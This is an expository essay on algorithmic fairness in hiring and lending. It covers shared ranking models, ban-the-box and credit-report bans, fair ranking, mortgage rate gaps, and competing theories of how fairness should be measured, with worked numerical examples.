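Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that shared models need not leave more people unemployed. If 90 firms each fill one job from the same 100 applicants, ten applicants will go without, whether the firms share one ranking model or each use their own. Under a shared ranking, all the firms prefer the same candidate, but only one can hire that person. The next firm hires the runner-up, so a candidate rejected by one firm may be hired by another. With separate rankings, a strong candidate whom all 90 firms rank second could get no job if each firm had a different favourite.

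Independent judgments lead to more hires only if firms hire everybody above a fixed score, and Hedden and Raghavan point out that this assumes there are extra jobs to fill. The assumption is more realistic in lending, because a bank can often lend to everyone it expects will repay, so the 90% and 99% example fits loans better than jobs.

Even with a fixed number of jobs, one group can lose out to another. Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski proved this in *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) for colleges that each rank applicants fairly, meaning that each group makes up the same share of applicants at every level of each ranking. If the colleges agree more closely about the members of one group, more of that group end up without a place.

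The same reasoning applies to employers. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply to two firms with 52 jobs each. Half of each group prefers the first firm, and the other half prefers the second. Each firm makes offers to the same percentage of both groups, and chooses that percentage to fill its jobs.

| How the two firms score applicants | Hired from A | Hired from B | People hired by the firm they prefer |
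|---|---|---|---|
| Independently for both groups | 52 | 52 | about 61 |
| Same scores for A, independent scores for B | 40 | 64 | 80 |
| Same scores for both groups | 52 | 52 | 104 |

In the second row, each firm makes offers to 40% of each group. Both choose the same 40 people from A, but their choices from B only partly overlap and cover 64 people. Each firm's offers satisfy demographic parity, yet it hires 20 people from A and 32 from B. An auditor who saw only the payroll might wrongly conclude that the firm's rule favoured B.

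The last column shows the advantage of agreement between firms. When both firms want the same people, many candidates receive two offers and can take the job they prefer, so the firms have to make offers further down their lists to fill their places. In Castera and colleagues' model, a person does best if the firms disagree about her own group and agree about everyone else.

Firms' decisions may agree more closely for some groups because the firms have less information about those groups and rely on the same source, as the two lenders did for group A. In the example, the gap would disappear if the lenders used shared scores for everyone or for no one. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in a single shared model than in the combined effect of many different ones.

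### Why firms choose the same model

So far we have taken the firms' models as given. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modeled two firms that each choose between their own evaluator and a more accurate shared algorithm. They proved that both firms may rationally choose the algorithm even though they would hire better people, on average, if neither did.

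Suppose three people apply, one outstanding and two ordinary, and two firms each hire one of them. The firms choose in random order. A firm's own evaluator ranks the outstanding applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The shared algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring her.

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
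|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better using the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms using it is an equilibrium. Each then has a 42.5% chance of hiring her, instead of the 44% it would have if both used their own evaluators. She goes without a job 15% of the time instead of 12%. When the algorithm ranks her last, neither firm hires her, whereas a second evaluator might not have made the same mistake as the first.

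The loss in this example is small, and such losses may usually be small. According to Hedden and Raghavan, when firms can choose their ranking method, the best possible set of hires is worth at most twice what the firms achieve in equilibrium. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no serious risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models. A shared model can do better than separate ones if it pools their information. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, firms hired the best people when they all used the average of their separate estimates. But these results concern the total value of the people hired, so they do not rule out a persistent disadvantage for one group.

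In other markets, firms may want their models to make similar predictions. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) simulated two firms that used census data to predict people's incomes. A firm sometimes chose a less accurate type of model because its predictions were closer to its rival's, which weakened competition between them. *Markets for Models* (2025) finds that firms selling predictions, for instance about borrowers' credit risk, may choose biased models to deter competitors. Gradwohl and colleagues treat the correlation between lenders as given, but these studies suggest that a regulator who changed one firm's model might also change which models its rivals chose.

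Firms that share a model can still use it differently. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) models firms that see the same score for each applicant, which is the applicant's chance of passing an interview. Suppose two firms can each interview one person, the two best applicants score 90% and 60%, and anyone who passes one firm's interview would pass the other's. If both firms interview the first applicant, each has a 45% chance of hiring her, since she can take only one job. Either firm would do better to interview the second applicant, who has a 60% chance of passing and no other offer. In equilibrium the firms interview different people, and together they fill an average of 1.5 jobs instead of 0.9.

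Firms that all pursue the same candidates may leave jobs unfilled, so the argument that a shared model leaves the same number of people without work may not always hold. Baek and colleagues found that a firm can't easily learn from its own records which applicants its rivals are interviewing. They conclude that the hiring platform would have to provide this information.

A firm that knows its rivals are already interviewing the second tenth of applicants might skip that group and interview the top tenth and the third tenth. An auditor who looked only at this firm would see it pass over better applicants for worse ones, which violates individual fairness, even though the skipped applicants had interviews elsewhere.

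## How employers and lenders respond to fairness rules and hidden information

Firms adjust to rules as well as to competitors. When a law hides one fact about applicants or constrains one step of a decision, the employer or lender still controls the other steps. An employer can guess the hidden fact from an applicant's group, or overrule the software that recommends candidates. A lender can approve a loan but charge more for it.

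### Guessing who has a criminal record

Many American job applications include a box that people with a criminal conviction must tick. "Ban the box" laws forbid employers to ask about convictions until late in the hiring process. *Ban-the-Box Laws* (Kaestner and Wang, 2024) cites a count of 37 states and 150 cities and counties with some such law. Supporters hope that employers who have already met a candidate will be less inclined to reject him for an old conviction. They also expect the laws to help Black men, who are more likely to have a conviction.

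The laws could have the opposite effect. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job. Ten from A and 30 from B have a criminal record, and the employer will not hire anyone who has one. Interviews cost money, so the employer interviews only people with at least an 80% chance of a clean record. If the application form asks about convictions, the employer interviews the 90 people from A and the 70 from B whose records are clean. If a law removes the question, the employer knows only that applicants from A have a 90% chance of a clean record and applicants from B have a 70% chance, so it interviews everyone from A and nobody from B. The ten people from A with records get interviews but will fail a later record check, and the 70 people from B with clean records lose their interviews.

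This is statistical discrimination. In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2017) tested whether employers engage in it. They sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after each place banned the box in 2015. The applications were for entry-level jobs, mainly at retail and restaurant chains. The researchers sent them in pairs, one with a distinctively Black name and the other with a distinctively white one, and assigned felony convictions at random.

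Convictions mattered a great deal where employers asked about them. These employers called back 8.2% of applicants with a conviction and 13.4% of those without. J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, a summary of the experiment, gives the callback rates by race at companies that had to remove the box:

| | Black applicants | White applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
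| Before the law | 10.7% | 11.5% | 0.8 points |
| After the law | 10.4% | 14.8% | 4.4 points |

White applicants received 7% more callbacks than Black applicants before the law and 43% more after it. Some companies had never asked about convictions, so the law did not affect them. In an earlier draft, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016), Agan and Starr used these companies to subtract any change in the gap that had other causes, and still found that the law had widened the gap by about 4 percentage points.

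The Black callback rate barely changed because two effects nearly cancelled out: Black applicants with convictions gained a little, and those without convictions lost substantially. Real Black applicants would probably fare worse than this average suggests, since most have no felony conviction and so belong to the group that lost. White applicants with convictions gained the most.

The experiment provides strong evidence that removing the box widened the gap, but employers' reasons are harder to establish. Agan and Starr think employers overestimated how much conviction rates differ by race, and a rough calculation supports them. They cite an estimate that 25% of Black Americans and 6% of other Americans have a felony conviction. If employers knew these rates and treated an applicant with an unknown record as a weighted average of applicants with and without convictions, the 19-point difference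 would add only about 1 point to the callback gap. To add 3.6 points, employers would have to believe that conviction rates differed by about 70 points. The calculation is only suggestive, because employers with a sharp cut-off, like the one in the example, could react more strongly to a small difference.

Some of the fictitious applicants had a GED, a certificate for people who did not finish high school, instead of a diploma. According to J-PAL, a GED predicts a criminal record much better than race does, yet it made no difference to callbacks. A careful statistician would not have used race and ignored the GED. An employer who rarely calls Black applicants also has few chances to discover that he has overestimated their conviction rate, much as the commuter in the earlier example never learns that the back road is clear.

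A measure on the employers' decisions would have detected this response. Black applicants' callback rate was 93% of white applicants' rate before the law, which passes the four-fifths rule, and 70% after it, which fails. An auditor who examined only the new application form would have found that the question about convictions had been removed, and might have considered the form fairer. A regulator could not have predicted from any measure on the old decisions how employers would respond to the new form.

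### From callbacks to employment

Fictitious applicants can't attend interviews, so Agan and Starr's experiment does not show who got jobs. Doleac and Hansen (2018), in *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"*, studied employment itself. They used data from 2004 to 2014 from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of about 60,000 households. Their main sample had 503,419 observations of men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree, about 12% of them Black. They compared employment changes in places that adopted a ban-the-box law with changes elsewhere in the same region.

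Young Black men without a degree became 3.4 percentage points less likely to have a job after a law took effect, a fall of about 5%. The drop for Hispanic men was 2.3 points, though the evidence was weaker.

Some details fit the theory that employers were guessing. Older Black men without a degree, who are less likely to have a recent conviction, became more likely to work, which a general dislike of Black workers would not explain. The harm to young Black men was smaller where Black people made up more of the population, and larger when unemployment was high. Employers can more easily avoid a whole group when it is small and there are many other job seekers.

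Later research has cast doubt on the fall in employment. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (2025) corrected errors in Doleac and Hansen's data on which places had ban-the-box laws. The estimate from the Current Population Survey stayed about the same. But the American Community Survey, which is much larger and should detect an effect of that size more easily, no longer showed one. The two surveys' results differed by more than chance would explain, and the paper found no convincing reason why.

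Kaestner and Wang extended the analysis to 2019. For the period up to early 2014, they too found that young Black men's employment fell by 3 to 4 percentage points where a law took effect. It rose by 2 to 3 points from then until 2019 and fell by about 2 points over the whole period, but neither of these two results was statistically significant.

Kaestner and Wang suspect that the earlier result was a fluke, although the stronger labour market in the later years might also have left employers less free to turn people away. That result came mostly from laws that covered only state government jobs. These laws seemed to reduce young Black men's employment by about 10 percentage points, although only about 2% of the sample worked in such jobs. The apparent effect was also close to zero in places with many state workers, where it should have been strongest. However, Kaestner and Wang's own data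 could not reliably detect small effects, so they do not rule out some harm.

Studies of how these laws affect people with criminal records also have mixed results. Evan Rose found that a 2013 law in Seattle made almost no difference to their employment or earnings. Employers may have run their checks later, or people with records may have kept applying to employers who did not mind. Kaestner and Wang describe a study of Massachusetts in which employment fell for people with records, though they doubt its comparison group. They also describe a national study in which such people's chance of a government job rose by 4 percentage points. The laws are also hard to enforce. In one survey of the Minneapolis area, 21% of businesses still asked about criminal records on their forms in 2016, despite a ban.

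The callback experiment and the doubts about employment are compatible. Agan and Starr studied companies that removed the box, whereas most of the laws before 2014 applied only to public employers. Also, a man who gets no callback from one restaurant chain may find a job at another. The evidence that individual employers discriminated more is therefore stronger than the evidence that Black men as a group lost work. In this case, a measure of one employer's decisions may reveal unfairness that hardly shows in market-wide employment figures.

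### Banning credit reports

Some states have also banned employers from using credit reports to screen applicants, partly because Black applicants have poorer credit on average. Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, estimate that these bans reduced the rate at which Black job-seekers found work by 3 percentage points. An earlier version of the paper reports that Black workers hired under a ban were 4 percentage points more likely to lose their new job involuntarily, as one might expect if employers had become worse at choosing suitable workers.

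The effect of banning credit reports depends on how informative they are compared with whatever employers use instead, even if employers hold no false beliefs. Bartik and Nelson estimate that credit checks help Black applicants because interviews and other screening tools are less reliable for them.

Suppose half of the 100 applicants in each group would do a job well, and an employer hires anyone with at least a 75% chance of doing so. In group A, 45 good workers and 5 poor ones interview well, compared with 35 and 15 in group B. Someone who interviews well therefore has a 90% chance of being a good worker in group A, but only a 70% chance in group B. If the employer relies on interviews alone, it hires 50 people from A and nobody from B. As in Phelps's model, an employer can reject a whole group because the test is less reliable for its members.

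Suppose the employer can now see credit reports. Seventy people in A have good credit, but only 40 in B. Thirty of those 40 are good workers, so good credit is a useful clue in B. If credit is otherwise unrelated to interview performance, 24 people from B will both interview well and have good credit, and 21 of them will be good workers. The employer hires all 24. It still hires the same 50 people from A because, even among those with bad credit, enough of the people who interview well are good workers. Banning credit reports would therefore leave B with 24 fewer jobs and A with the same number, even though B has worse credit.

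An auditor who checked equal opportunity would find a gap with or without the ban. With credit reports, the employer hires 90% of A's good workers and 42% of B's. Under the ban, it still hires 90% of A's but none of B's. The measure correctly shows that the ban made things worse, but only if the auditor applies it to the employer's final decisions. An auditor who instead compared the two groups' credit scores would have recommended the ban.

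*No More Credit Score* (Shoag, 2016) gives more direct evidence that employers adjusted. After the bans, employers asked for more education and experience in job advertisements. This change is easier to interpret than a change in employment, because employers write the advertisements themselves. Employment rose in the neighbourhoods with the lowest credit scores, so the bans helped some of the people they were meant for. People with middling-to-low scores, people under 22 and Black workers did relatively worse.

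Giving employers more information about applicants can raise Black employment. Doleac and Hansen describe a study by Wozniak, who found that Black employment rose by between 7% and 30% when employers required drug tests. Applicants who did not use drugs could prove it to employers who would otherwise have used race to guess whether they did.

A similar problem arises in lending when a law deletes old defaults from people's credit records. *The Equilibrium Effects of Asymmetric Information* explains that defaulters benefit if lenders now consider them less risky, but people who never defaulted may be worse off because lenders can no longer tell the two groups apart.

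### Employers who choose from a fair ranking

A fairness rule may also apply only to software that advises a human. On sites such as TaskRabbit, where people hire others for odd jobs, an algorithm ranks the candidates and the customer chooses. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, tested whether a fairer ranking leads customers to choose more women.

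In one study, 1,079 people recruited online played the part of employers. Each saw three lists of candidates, one each for moving furniture, staffing an event and shopping, and chose four people from each list in order of preference. Every list had ten real TaskRabbit candidates, seven men and three women. Some participants saw TaskRabbit's own order, in which most of the women were near the bottom. Others saw a random order or a fair ranking that put the women second, fourth and sixth.

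| Job | Women among first choices, TaskRabbit's order and fair ranking | Women among all four choices, TaskRabbit's order and fair ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Moving | 10% and 28% | 23% and 29% |
| Event staffing | 16% and 29% | 30% and 32% |
| Shopping | 21% and 28% | 29% and 33% |

The fair ranking made women much more likely to be someone's first choice, but had less effect on how many women made the final four. It worked best when women had records similar to the men's. In one set of candidates, nobody had completed more than two jobs, and the fair ranking raised women's share of the choices for moving jobs from 12% to 22%. In another, the women had completed far fewer jobs than most of the men, and their share rose only from 17% to 18%.

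The candidates' experience does not fully explain participants' choices. Sühr and colleagues also swapped the candidates' genders, so that three men had the weaker records. Under the fair ranking, participants gave those men 23% of their choices for moving jobs, compared with 18% for women with the same records. This comparison was exploratory, but a broader analysis also found that participants were less inclined to choose women for moving than for event staffing.

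A fairness measure applied to the ranking cannot detect this preference, because the women ranked second, fourth and sixth for every job. An auditor would have to look at whom people chose.

The participants were not resisting a fairness rule, however, because nobody told them that the ranking had one. They believed it reflected how likely candidates were to be hired and do the job well, but they also had their own views about candidates and followed the ranking only in part. In a sample of the longer written explanations, about 12% of participants reported trying to choose equal numbers of men and women, and some favoured one sex for one job and made up for it in another. Real employers have more at stake than a 15-cent bonus, and might follow the ranking more closely or less closely than the participants did.

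### Equal approval at unequal interest rates

Lenders decide at least two things about each applicant, whether to lend and at what interest rate. A fairness measure on approvals covers only the first. Gradwohl and colleagues' measure for competing lenders has the same limit, since it covers whether a borrower gets an offer but not the interest rate.

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, compared the interest rates that American mortgage borrowers pay. Such comparisons are usually difficult because a higher rate may reflect a higher risk of default. They avoided much of this problem by studying loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that take on the default risk and charge the lender a set price for it. If two borrowers fall into the same price category, a difference in their rates cannot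 be compensation for the lender's default risk.

In a 2019 draft, Bartlett and colleagues found that Black and Latino borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more in interest than otherwise equivalent borrowers when buying a home, and 0.036 points more when refinancing. On a $300,000 loan, the first gap is about $237 a year. In a 2018 draft, they estimated that a gap of about this size equaled 14% of a lender's average profit on a loan. In the published paper, which also covers loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, they estimate that the differences cost minority borrowers more than $450 million a year.

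According to the 2019 draft, discrimination led lenders to reject between 0.74 and 1.3 million minority applications from 2009 to 2015. Online lenders, which rely more on algorithms, did not discriminate in approvals, but their gap in interest rates was similar to other lenders' on loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The gap was smaller on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. An auditor who checked only the online lenders' approvals would have missed the gaps in interest rates.

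Bartlett and colleagues suggest that algorithms may charge more where lenders face little competition, or may identify borrowers who are unlikely to shop around. Suppose all borrowers are equally likely to repay, and a lender approves everyone without considering race. It charges 4.1% to people who compare offers and 4.5% to people who don't. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B compare offers, group A pays 4.26% on average and group B pays 4.34%. The gap of 0.08 percentage points is about the size of the one in the data.

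This is close to Fish and Stark's hiring game. A borrower who expects no better offer accepts a worse one, and the lender profits from knowing this. An auditor might not notice, depending on which differences between borrowers she treats as relevant. If she compared only borrowers who shopped around equally, the gap would disappear, just as the gap in salary bids on Hired.com disappeared once Roussille controlled for requested salary.

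The explanation remains a conjecture, and the rate gap could have other causes. For instance, some borrowers accept a higher rate in return for lower upfront fees. The comparison also doesn't show that lenders moved their discrimination from approvals to prices in response to fair-lending law. Researchers would have to follow the same lenders before and after a rule change to show that.

### Who gains when predictions improve

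More accurate predictions by lenders can also make prices more unequal. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) predicted default on American mortgages with both a traditional statistical model and machine learning. They then used a simple model of the credit market to estimate how approvals and interest rates would change if lenders switched to machine learning.

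Groups gain unequally partly because a traditional model may fit a straight line to a curved relationship. In this example, default becomes much more common at high levels of debt, and each group has 100 borrowers.

| Debt | True chance of default | Traditional prediction | Machine learning prediction | Borrowers in A | Borrowers in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 0.5% | 2% | 10 | 40 |
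| Medium | 3% | 4.5% | 3% | 80 | 20 |
| High | 10% | 8.5% | 10% | 10 | 40 |

The straight line that best fits these borrowers overestimates default risk at medium debt and underestimates it at both extremes. Average debt is the same in groups A and B, but debt varies more in B. The traditional model predicts that 4.5% of each group will default, while machine learning correctly predicts 3.6% for A and 5.4% for B. If lenders set interest rates by predicted risk, switching to machine learning will lower rates for 80% of A and raise them for 80% of B.

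Machine learning can also disadvantage one group by inferring a borrower's race from a combination of other facts. The lender's predictions would then depend on race even if the lender never recorded it. Fuster and colleagues treat this as a separate mechanism from the curve in the example.

In their mortgage data, Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the new predictions. Differences in interest rates grew, both between groups and within them. But the researchers write in a VoxEU column that machine learning benefits disadvantaged groups when lenders decide whether to grant a mortgage at all.

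Whether the lender looks fairer therefore depends on the measure. Approvals would improve for disadvantaged borrowers, but the gap in average rates would widen. In the example, the new model is also more accurate within each group, because the old one overestimated A's risk and underestimated B's. Someone who thinks borrowers should pay for their own risk could call the new rates fairer, because A had been paying for some of B's defaults, but someone who blames B's riskier debts on past discrimination might prefer the old rates.

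Fuster and colleagues used data on real loans but calculated how lenders would respond to machine learning. A group's average interest rate can rise because lenders start approving riskier members who previously got no loan. Those borrowers may be better off, even though they make the gap in rates between groups look worse.

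## What fairness should be measured on: the rival proposals

Critics of classifier measures disagree about what to measure instead. Some would measure how people behave once they have responded to a rule, some what people gain or lose, and some whether people deal with each other as equals. The choice of measure matters because a lender that switches to machine learning can look fairer when judged by approvals and less fair when judged by interest rates. Classifier measures also have defenders, and most of the relevant law still relies on them.

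### Whether groups that start out alike end up alike

*Strategic best-response fairness framework for fair machine learning* (Shimao, Khern-Am-Nuai and colleagues, 2025) defines fairness by how groups behave once an algorithm is in use. The definition applies to groups that start out identical and whose members get the same payoffs in the same circumstances. An algorithm is strategic best-response fair if these groups behave identically in equilibrium, even when it learned from biased data. For example, if two groups have the same abilities and would gain equally from a job, but one becomes less qualified after employers adopt a hiring algorithm, the algorithm is the likely cause.

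Suppose the job is worth 1 to everyone, and the cost of training for it is spread evenly from 0 to 2 in both groups. Group A trains at one college and group B at another. The diplomas are equally good evidence of skill, but managers used to distrust B's college and rarely promoted its graduates, so an algorithm that learned from the promotion records gives B's diploma little weight. A diploma raises an applicant's chance of being hired from 20% to 80% in group A, but only from 20% to 40% in group B.

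| Rule | Reward for training, in A and B | Share that trains, in A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore group membership | 0.6 and 0.2 | 30% and 10% |
| Demographic parity | 0.6 and 0.16 | 30% and 8% |
| Equal error rates | 0.6 and 0.6 | 30% and 30% |

The first rule doesn't use an applicant's group, but it does use their college, so members of B have less reason to train. In the second row, the firm reaches demographic parity by accepting extra applicants from B at random. This helps untrained applicants more than trained ones, because more of them would otherwise have been rejected, so even fewer people train. In the third row, the firm gives both diplomas the same weight, and this is the only rule of the three that is strategic best-response fair.

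An earlier conference version, *Strategic Best Response Fairness in Fair Machine Learning* (2022), found that many existing fair algorithms fail the test. Rules that ignore group membership can fail by being too lenient as well as too strict. In an example from Komiyama and Shimao, unqualified people in a large group score 0 on average and qualified people score 1, while in a small group the averages are 10 and 11. A firm that uses one cut-off for both groups will set it at about 0.5 to suit the large group. Nearly everyone in the small group then gets in, qualified or not, so few of them make the effort to qualify.

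According to *Addressing Fairness in Machine Learning Predictions*, equal error rates are the exception, but algorithms that enforce them are unusable in many practical settings. The paper proposes a new class of algorithms that would reduce differences in both predictions and behaviour without explicitly using the sensitive trait. Burke's article on this McGill University research, *Overcoming Bias in AI Technologies*, explains that the method suppresses the links between a trait such as race and the other facts about an applicant. For example, Black students may have lower school grades because more of them attend schools in poor areas, although the grades are weak predictors of how they will perform after university. The method might select fewer people from such groups than demographic parity would, but the people it selects should be similarly qualified.

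The advantage of the best-response test is that it can single out the algorithm's own contribution to inequality. If the groups start out alike, a difference in talent cannot explain a later gap. The test also answers Patty and Penn's call for fairness notions that allow for changes in the traits an algorithm is meant to measure.

The main weakness of comparing groups' behaviour is that real groups rarely start out alike. They may differ in savings, schooling or family duties, so the algorithm may not be the cause of a difference in their behaviour. Penn and Patty can equalise behaviour between groups with different costs, but only by attaching unequal consequences to the same decision.

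Groups can also behave identically because a rule discourages all of them. In Coate and Loury's example, even the strict standard passes the test if employers apply it to everyone. Fish and Stark's firm, which offers everyone the same low wage, would also pass, since every candidate accepts.

Finally, an auditor has to predict the equilibrium a rule will produce. Demographic parity, for instance, can equalise two groups or lead to a patronizing equilibrium, depending on the costs of qualifying and the size of the minority. An auditor who misjudges either could approve a harmful rule or reject a useful one.

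The training data are another problem. Equal error rates work in the diploma example because the firm knows who is really qualified. If it instead counts people as qualified only when its managers promoted them, it may equalise the wrong error rates.

### What people gain, and who chooses the goal

Welfare measures assess whether people are better off, while a best-response test compares only their behaviour. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) proposes judging a decision rule from the position of someone who does not know which of the affected people they will be. The philosopher John Rawls made this "veil of ignorance" famous as a way to choose fair principles for a society. A person behind the veil would care about equality, but also about how much people get on average and the risk of being one of the losers.

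Suppose one of three rules will apply to 100 people, and each person's satisfaction is the square root of the money they get. An extra dollar then adds more satisfaction for someone who has little.

| Rule | What people get | Average money | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | $100 each | $100 | 10 |
| Uneven | $225 for half, $144 for half | $184.50 | 13.5 |
| All or nothing | $400 for half, nothing for half | $200 | 10 |

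Someone who cared only about equality would choose the first rule, even though everyone gets more under the second, while someone who cared only about the average would choose the third. A person behind the veil would choose the second, because its average is high and everyone gets something.

Existing fairness measures already make a crude assumption about welfare. Gradwohl and colleagues point out that demographic parity amounts to giving every accepted applicant a benefit of 1 and everyone else 0. Equal opportunity does the same but counts only deserving applicants. Both measures treat a job at a wage of 0.5 as equal to the same job at 1.5, so they do not capture low pay. A welfare measure can use the actual wage instead.

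Kasy and Abebe (2020) argue more broadly, in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, that the leading definitions of fairness legitimise inequalities justified by "merit", cover only how the algorithm itself treats people, and leave out inequality within groups. They recommend asking how introducing an algorithm changes inequality in the population.

The answer can differ sharply from the result of a fairness measure. In the first hiring example, 50 of the 100 applicants from group A and 20 of the 100 from group B are qualified. Suppose the employer has 70 jobs and used to fill them by lottery, which gave each group about 35. It now buys a program that identifies qualified people without error, and hires 50 from A and 20 from B. The program satisfies equal opportunity, equal error rates and predictive parity, but it has moved about 15 jobs from B to A. Within each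 group, it has probably also moved jobs towards people who already had better prospects.

The employer may still be right to use the program, since 70 qualified people do more work than 70 people chosen at random. But "merit" here means usefulness to the employer. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) cites Kasy and Abebe's point that an algorithm that is fair among people of equal merit, as the decision-maker defines it, can reinforce existing inequality.

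Their other question concerns power. In *Fairness, equality, and power in algorithmic decision making*, slides on the same research, Abebe and Kasy (2021) ask who gets to pick an algorithm's objective. One can also infer from decisions whose interests they serve. Suppose a loan would benefit an applicant by $500 but cost the bank an expected $50. Refusing it makes sense only if a dollar gained by the applicant counts for less than ten cents lost by the bank. That is no surprise in a business, but a fairness measure that takes the bank's objective as given will never reveal it.

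Traffic cameras in Chicago show why the choice of objective matters. Patty and Penn describe a ProPublica investigation that found that in 2020 households in majority-Black areas received tickets at more than three times the rate of households in majority-white areas. The cameras probably do not distinguish drivers by race, and the gap arguably comes from differences in speed limits and driving conditions across the city. City officials defended the cameras as a way to prevent deaths, and Black residents were twice as likely as white residents to die in traffic accidents in 2017. But when the city lowered the speed at which drivers get a ticket, some people suspected it wanted the revenue.

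Comparing ticket rates cannot settle this dispute. A welfare measure would weigh the fines against the injuries and deaths that the cameras prevent. Someone concerned with power would ask whether a city government short of money should decide how many fines to issue.

Both approaches need far more information than a classifier measure does. Calculating welfare requires comparing what a job, a loan or a fine means to different people, and estimating an algorithm's effect on inequality requires knowing what would have happened without it. Researchers with hundreds of thousands of survey responses still disagree about whether ban-the-box laws reduced Black men's employment, and the effect of one firm's hiring software would usually be much harder to detect.

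Power is even harder to turn into a test. A regulator can find out who chose an algorithm's objective, but she has no way to measure whether that person had too much control over it. Kasy and Abebe's question may therefore be more useful to legislators deciding who should run a system than to auditors inspecting it.

### Whether people deal with each other as equals

A person can have a good income and still depend on someone else's whims. Elizabeth Anderson's 1999 essay *What Is the Point of Equality?* criticised egalitarian theories for focusing on how to distribute goods. Luck egalitarianism, for example, holds that people may be worse off than others because of their own choices but not because of bad luck. Anderson argued that such theories neglect many people, including parents who stay at home to care for their children. She also objected that officials would have to pry into people's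 lives to decide what each person deserved.

Anderson thinks egalitarians should aim to end oppression and create a community in which "people stand in relations of equality to others" (quoted in Fish and Stark). Two people are equals in this sense if each accepts a duty to justify their conduct to the other by principles the other can accept. Money matters mainly as a means to this equality, so people need enough to avoid oppression and take part in society as equals, and nobody should be so rich that they gain outsized influence over others.

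Fish and Stark adopt this theory because they see the same faults in fairness measures. A firm can treat everybody equally badly and still pass. Decision-makers also have a great deal of control over the test, because they choose which data define a qualified person, which traits count as sensitive and which people can bypass the algorithm. For instance, an audit of the hiring software would miss an executive's nephew who got a job through a phone call.

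Their definition of blatant unfairness addresses these concerns by setting an absolute minimum payoff and requiring no test of merit. It also applies to the whole equilibrium, so a firm can't claim to be fair in one narrow step while controlling who takes part.

But a payoff threshold is a poor substitute for equal standing. Suppose two employees each earn 1.5 in Fish and Stark's game. One can object to an order and keep her job, while the other never objects because she knows she would lose hers. Since their payoffs are the same, neither case is blatantly unfair by Fish and Stark's definition, although Anderson would hardly call the second employee her manager's equal. Fish and Stark use people's likely reactions to work out which outcomes are equilibria, but then judge the fairness of those outcomes only by payoffs.

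One could reduce the second employee's payoff to reflect her subordination. If that brought it below zero, the definition would apply. But then someone would have to put a number on how bad it is to fear one's manager, and both parties would have to agree with it. This brings back the kind of outside judgement that Anderson wanted to avoid.

An outcome can also be unfair by Fish and Stark's definition when nobody dominates anybody. Suppose two shopkeepers own the only shops on a run-down street. If both renovate, each earns 1. If only one does, she loses 1 and the other earns nothing. If neither does, both earn nothing. Doing nothing is an equilibrium, since neither gains by renovating alone, but both would be better off in the equilibrium where both renovate. The definition therefore makes doing nothing blatantly unfair to each of them, even though they are equals who have failed to coordinate.

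Fish and Stark say that relational equality extends to dignity at work and to democratic decisions, and that formal modelling alone cannot achieve it. But they claim that preventing blatant unfairness is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, to prevent racial discrimination in hiring markets. The definition is most convincing as a warning sign for one kind of bad relationship, in which one party takes all the gains and the other knows of no better option.

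Zhang (2022), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, applies relational equality outside the labour market, as a standard for the tools that courts use to predict whether a defendant will endanger the public before trial. Power relations are even harder to ignore there than in hiring, because a defendant can't choose another court.

### The case for measuring the classifier

An employer chooses its hiring rule, but not what its rivals pay, what schools teach or what applicants believe about the market. This is a strong reason to judge the employer by its rule. If the law required equal opportunity under competition, a lender could suddenly be breaking it because another lender changed its software, and each could reasonably blame the other.

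Firms also have the data for a classifier measure, at least for demographic parity, because they know who applied and whom they accepted, although they may not know everyone's race or sex. But a firm that wanted to avoid blatant unfairness could hardly find out in advance which other equilibria were possible.

Measures on the classifier detect much unfairness that comes from interaction, such as the unequal incentives in Coate and Loury's loop and the wider racial gap in callbacks after employers stopped asking about criminal records. They can also reveal problems that don't show up in market-wide figures, as with pymetrics' recommendations.

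*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) offers a philosophical defence of group measures. They think many researchers are wrong to treat these measures as mathematical versions of egalitarianism, the theory that people should get equal shares, because theories of justice usually concern individuals. In their account of "approximate justice", one first chooses a theory of how benefits should be distributed among individuals. No real system will follow that theory perfectly, so group measures are then used to test whether the departures from it fall more heavily on some groups than on others.

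They illustrate this with a teacher whose students all deserve a B, but who gives a B to everyone in a large group and a C to everyone in a small one. There are so few Cs that grades vary little overall, so the distribution might count as approximately just, but comparing the two groups' averages exposes the bias. The opposite case is a bank clerk who decides on loans by tossing a coin. The two groups get loans at about the same rate, but many people who would repay are turned down for no reason. An auditor therefore needs to check both the difference between group averages and how much outcomes vary among equally deserving people.

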